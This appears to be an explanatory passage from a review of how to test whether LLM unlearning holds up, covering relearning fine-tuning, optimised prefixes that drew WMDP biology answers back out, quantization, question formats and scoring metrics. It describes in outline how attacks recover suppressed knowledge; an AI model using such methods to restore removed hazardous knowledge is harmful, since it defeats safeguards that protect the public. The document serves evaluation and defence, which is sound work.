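| Attacker's access | The weights |
| Attack data | 1,200 other forgotten dates, none of them in the test |
| Budget | Up to six epochs, six learning rates, three random orders |
| Model scored | The best epoch of any run |
| Question format | 300 four-option questions, scored by letter |
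| Utility | MMLU within two points of the original, before and after the attack |
| Control | The original model after the same retraining |
| Adaptive attack | None |

The claim then becomes:

> In 18 fine-tuning runs on other forgotten dates, accuracy on 300 held-out dates rose from 0.30 to at most 0.60. The original model scored 0.72 after the same training, and guessing scores 0.25. General ability stayed within two points of the original. The tests did not include adaptive attacks, quantization or open-ended questions.

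Few readers would call that robust.

### When the attack supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that an attack can add information to a model, which evaluators then mistake for knowledge that survived unlearning. They also argue that the verdict on whether a model has forgotten can depend on the format of the questions.

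To test the first point, Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors, ten for each. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these people, yet its accuracy on the held-out questions rose considerably. Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to patterns that run through the whole dataset. Practice with multiple-choice questions could also have helped, and with ten questions per author, a random split would put questions about the same person in both the training and test sets. Under any of these explanations, an evaluator who attacked an unlearned model this way would see accuracy rise even if no knowledge had survived.

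They make a similar case against the 100-token prefix that Łucki and colleagues optimised to draw biology answers out of an RMU model. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the prefix can carry

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx1{,}500\ \text{bits}$$

and they estimate that the correct answers it produced amount to about 1,430 bits (55% of 1,300 answers, at two bits each). So the prefix has room for the answers, although the handful of questions used to find it makes it unlikely that it contained them.

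In a more worrying experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that model. The same prefix raised the ordinary Llama model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The overfitted model had been trained on the answers, so the prefix may have encoded some of them, or it may simply have made the small model better at multiple-choice exams. Optimising a second prefix on the ordinary model would help to distinguish these explanations. Either way, a model that had unlearned nothing gained 14 points, so an evaluator should always try the attack on the model from before unlearning too.

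### When the format decides the result

A program can score a multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, or by comparing the average log probability of each answer's full text. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored unlearned models to about the original accuracy when scored by letter but not by text, especially for NPO. The prefix attack reached 53.9% accuracy when scored by letter, but only 26.3% when the model had to write its answers.

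The format of the training data also matters. Feng and colleagues retrained one model that had unlearned from questions and another that had unlearned from documents. Relearning usually took fewer examples when their format matched that of the unlearning data. An attacker who knows how the developer unlearned therefore has an advantage, and a description of the attack should say whether the attacker knew this.

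A third comparison used the adversarial compression ratio, which divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A ratio above one suggests memorisation, because the text is longer than the prompt that produced it. The correct letter was only slightly harder to elicit after RMU or NPO than before when the model had to pick it from four, but much harder when it had to be the most likely of all possible tokens. When the model had to write out the answer, the attack succeeded less often after RMU but more often after NPO. Yet the median ratio for written biology answers fell under both methods, from 2.50 to 1.25 for RMU and 1.58 for NPO, so the success rate and the median ratio give conflicting results on whether NPO helped.

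Feng and colleagues' label "inconclusive" seems too strong for some of the results they criticise. If a controlled attack restores a model's answers in one format, as training on ten general biology papers did for a model unlearned with RMU, the attack has succeeded even if the model scores low in another format. The criticism is much more damaging to claims that a method works, because a developer who tests one format may have suppressed only answers in that format.

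Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", an estimate of how much information the attack adds, and publish a table of results across question formats. They also propose memorisation tests as a high bar for showing that unlearning has failed. The model fails if it can still produce a text from a much shorter prompt, but the test is inconclusive if it can't. The injection budget is the hardest proposal to apply, since nobody has a good way to count how many bits a model absorbs from fine-tuning. Reporting how much the same attack improves a model never trained on the forgotten material would serve much the same purpose.

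### Testing the tests

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) examined which forgetting scores can be trusted. They trained 30 versions of a small Llama model on material about 20 TOFU authors, in various formats, and 30 on similar material without those authors. They rated each score's "faithfulness" by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model from the first group above one from the second, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

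They then took about 400 unlearned models and discarded any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or had not forgotten by the score in question. They rounded the rest to four bits and, separately, retrained them on the forget set. The rating for relearning compares how fast the score rises in a never-trained model and in the unlearned one:

$$R=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{gain of never-trained model}}{\text{gain of unlearned model}}\right)$$

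If the never-trained model gains 0.10 and the unlearned one gains 0.40, R is 0.25, so the knowledge was not yet gone when the score indicated it was.

| Score | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Membership inference, from the prediction loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

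Extraction strength did best overall. The paraphrase score shows a weakness of the relearning rating, because a score that detects knowledge poorly may also fail to detect its return. These results are for facts inserted into a model with one billion weights, so extraction strength may not be the best choice for knowledge from pretraining.

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods after 27 tuning trials for each. SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the original model, ranked first with a score of 0.53, and RMU scored 0.52. Combining the scores differently changed the order considerably. The ranking covers memorisation, privacy and utility, but not relearning or quantization, so a high rank is no evidence that forgetting will last.

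### What recent papers report

Robustness is still easy to leave out. Sondej and colleagues note that neither TOFU nor MUSE includes a relearning attack. Of the twelve methods that Fan and colleagues compare, they list only five as having had a model-level test before, and four of those five were designed to be robust. Papers that do test relearning still differ on basic points:

| Paper | Attack data | When the evaluator scores the model | How utility enters |
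|---|---|---|---|
| Sondej and colleagues | Separate from the test items | Best of ten epochs | Same limit on drift for every method |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | Separate from the test facts | Highest smoothed score | Unlearning stops according to the loss on Wikipedia text |
| Fan and colleagues | The forget set | After 100 steps | Separate scores for exams and written answers |
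| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | The forget set, which is also the test | After one epoch | Part of a combined score |

Sondej and colleagues come closest to stating all the limits of their claim. They distinguish attackers who have the weights from those who can only send prompts, include an adaptive attack, and say where their evidence is limited. Their fine-tuning attack covers all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but their few-shot and adaptive attacks cover only two models and two datasets. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also state their limits clearly, though their relearning test used a single random seed.

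### Matching tests to uses

For a closed model, the main test is a varied set of prompts, and model-level attacks serve only as a safety margin. The prompts should include worked examples, since one Llama model unlearned with NPO scored 0.511 on biology when the prompt included five of them, against 0.517 for the original model. They should also include conversations. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), for example, has models answer WMDP questions and then correct themselves, and records how many answers change between rounds.

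A company that sells fine-tuning should test what customers can do with its filters and limits switched on. Ordinary fine-tuning jobs, such as training on school mathematics, matter as much as malicious ones because they are far more common. The company should also test fine-tuning on harmless questions worded like the deleted ones, as Yoon and colleagues did.

Models with open weights need the widest search for attacks, including quantization, pruning, changes to activations and adaptive fine-tuning. The developer cannot recall or repair a model after release, so the best attack anyone finds will remain available to everyone.

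The target is different for a request to delete data. The unlearned model should behave like one that never had the data, so forgetting too much is also a failure. In Dorna and colleagues' ranking, gradient difference had the highest score for forgetting, 0.97, while a model trained without the data scored 0.31. Gradient difference came last overall because its behaviour was so unlike that model's. The developer should compare the unlearned model with one trained without the data under the same relearning attack, test for membership inference, and consider whether someone who kept the previous release could find the deleted text by comparing versions. Fan and colleagues say developers should also check that a request is legitimate and keep a record of what they removed, since people could use a very robust method to suppress legitimate information.

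### Cheap tests and worst-case tests

Fan and colleagues test every method with the same four runs, one relearning and three out-of-domain, all at one learning rate. Testing twelve methods this way takes 48 runs. Hossain and colleagues search for the worst case using nine attacks, with 40 combinations of settings for each attack. Their search would take 4,320 runs for the same twelve methods.

A small laboratory can do the 48 runs, and another team can repeat them. A fixed test also makes it easier to compare results across several years of papers. But it may happen to favor one method over another, which seems to explain RMU's good result after a short run on school mathematics. Developers can also tune a method until it passes a known test.

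Worst-case search avoids much of this, but the more an attack trains a model, the more it may teach it, so the control needs an equally thorough search. The results may also fail to separate good methods from bad ones. All of Hossain and colleagues' models failed under their worst attack, so a developer learns that none is safe to rely on, but little about which approach is improving. Hossain and colleagues also report the average over malicious attacks, as a rough guide to how much an attacker would need to search.

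One successful, controlled attack is enough to refute a claim of forgetting, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort and drop the methods that fail. Methods that pass deserve more extensive attacks, and a developer who plans to release the weights should run those attacks before saying the knowledge is gone.
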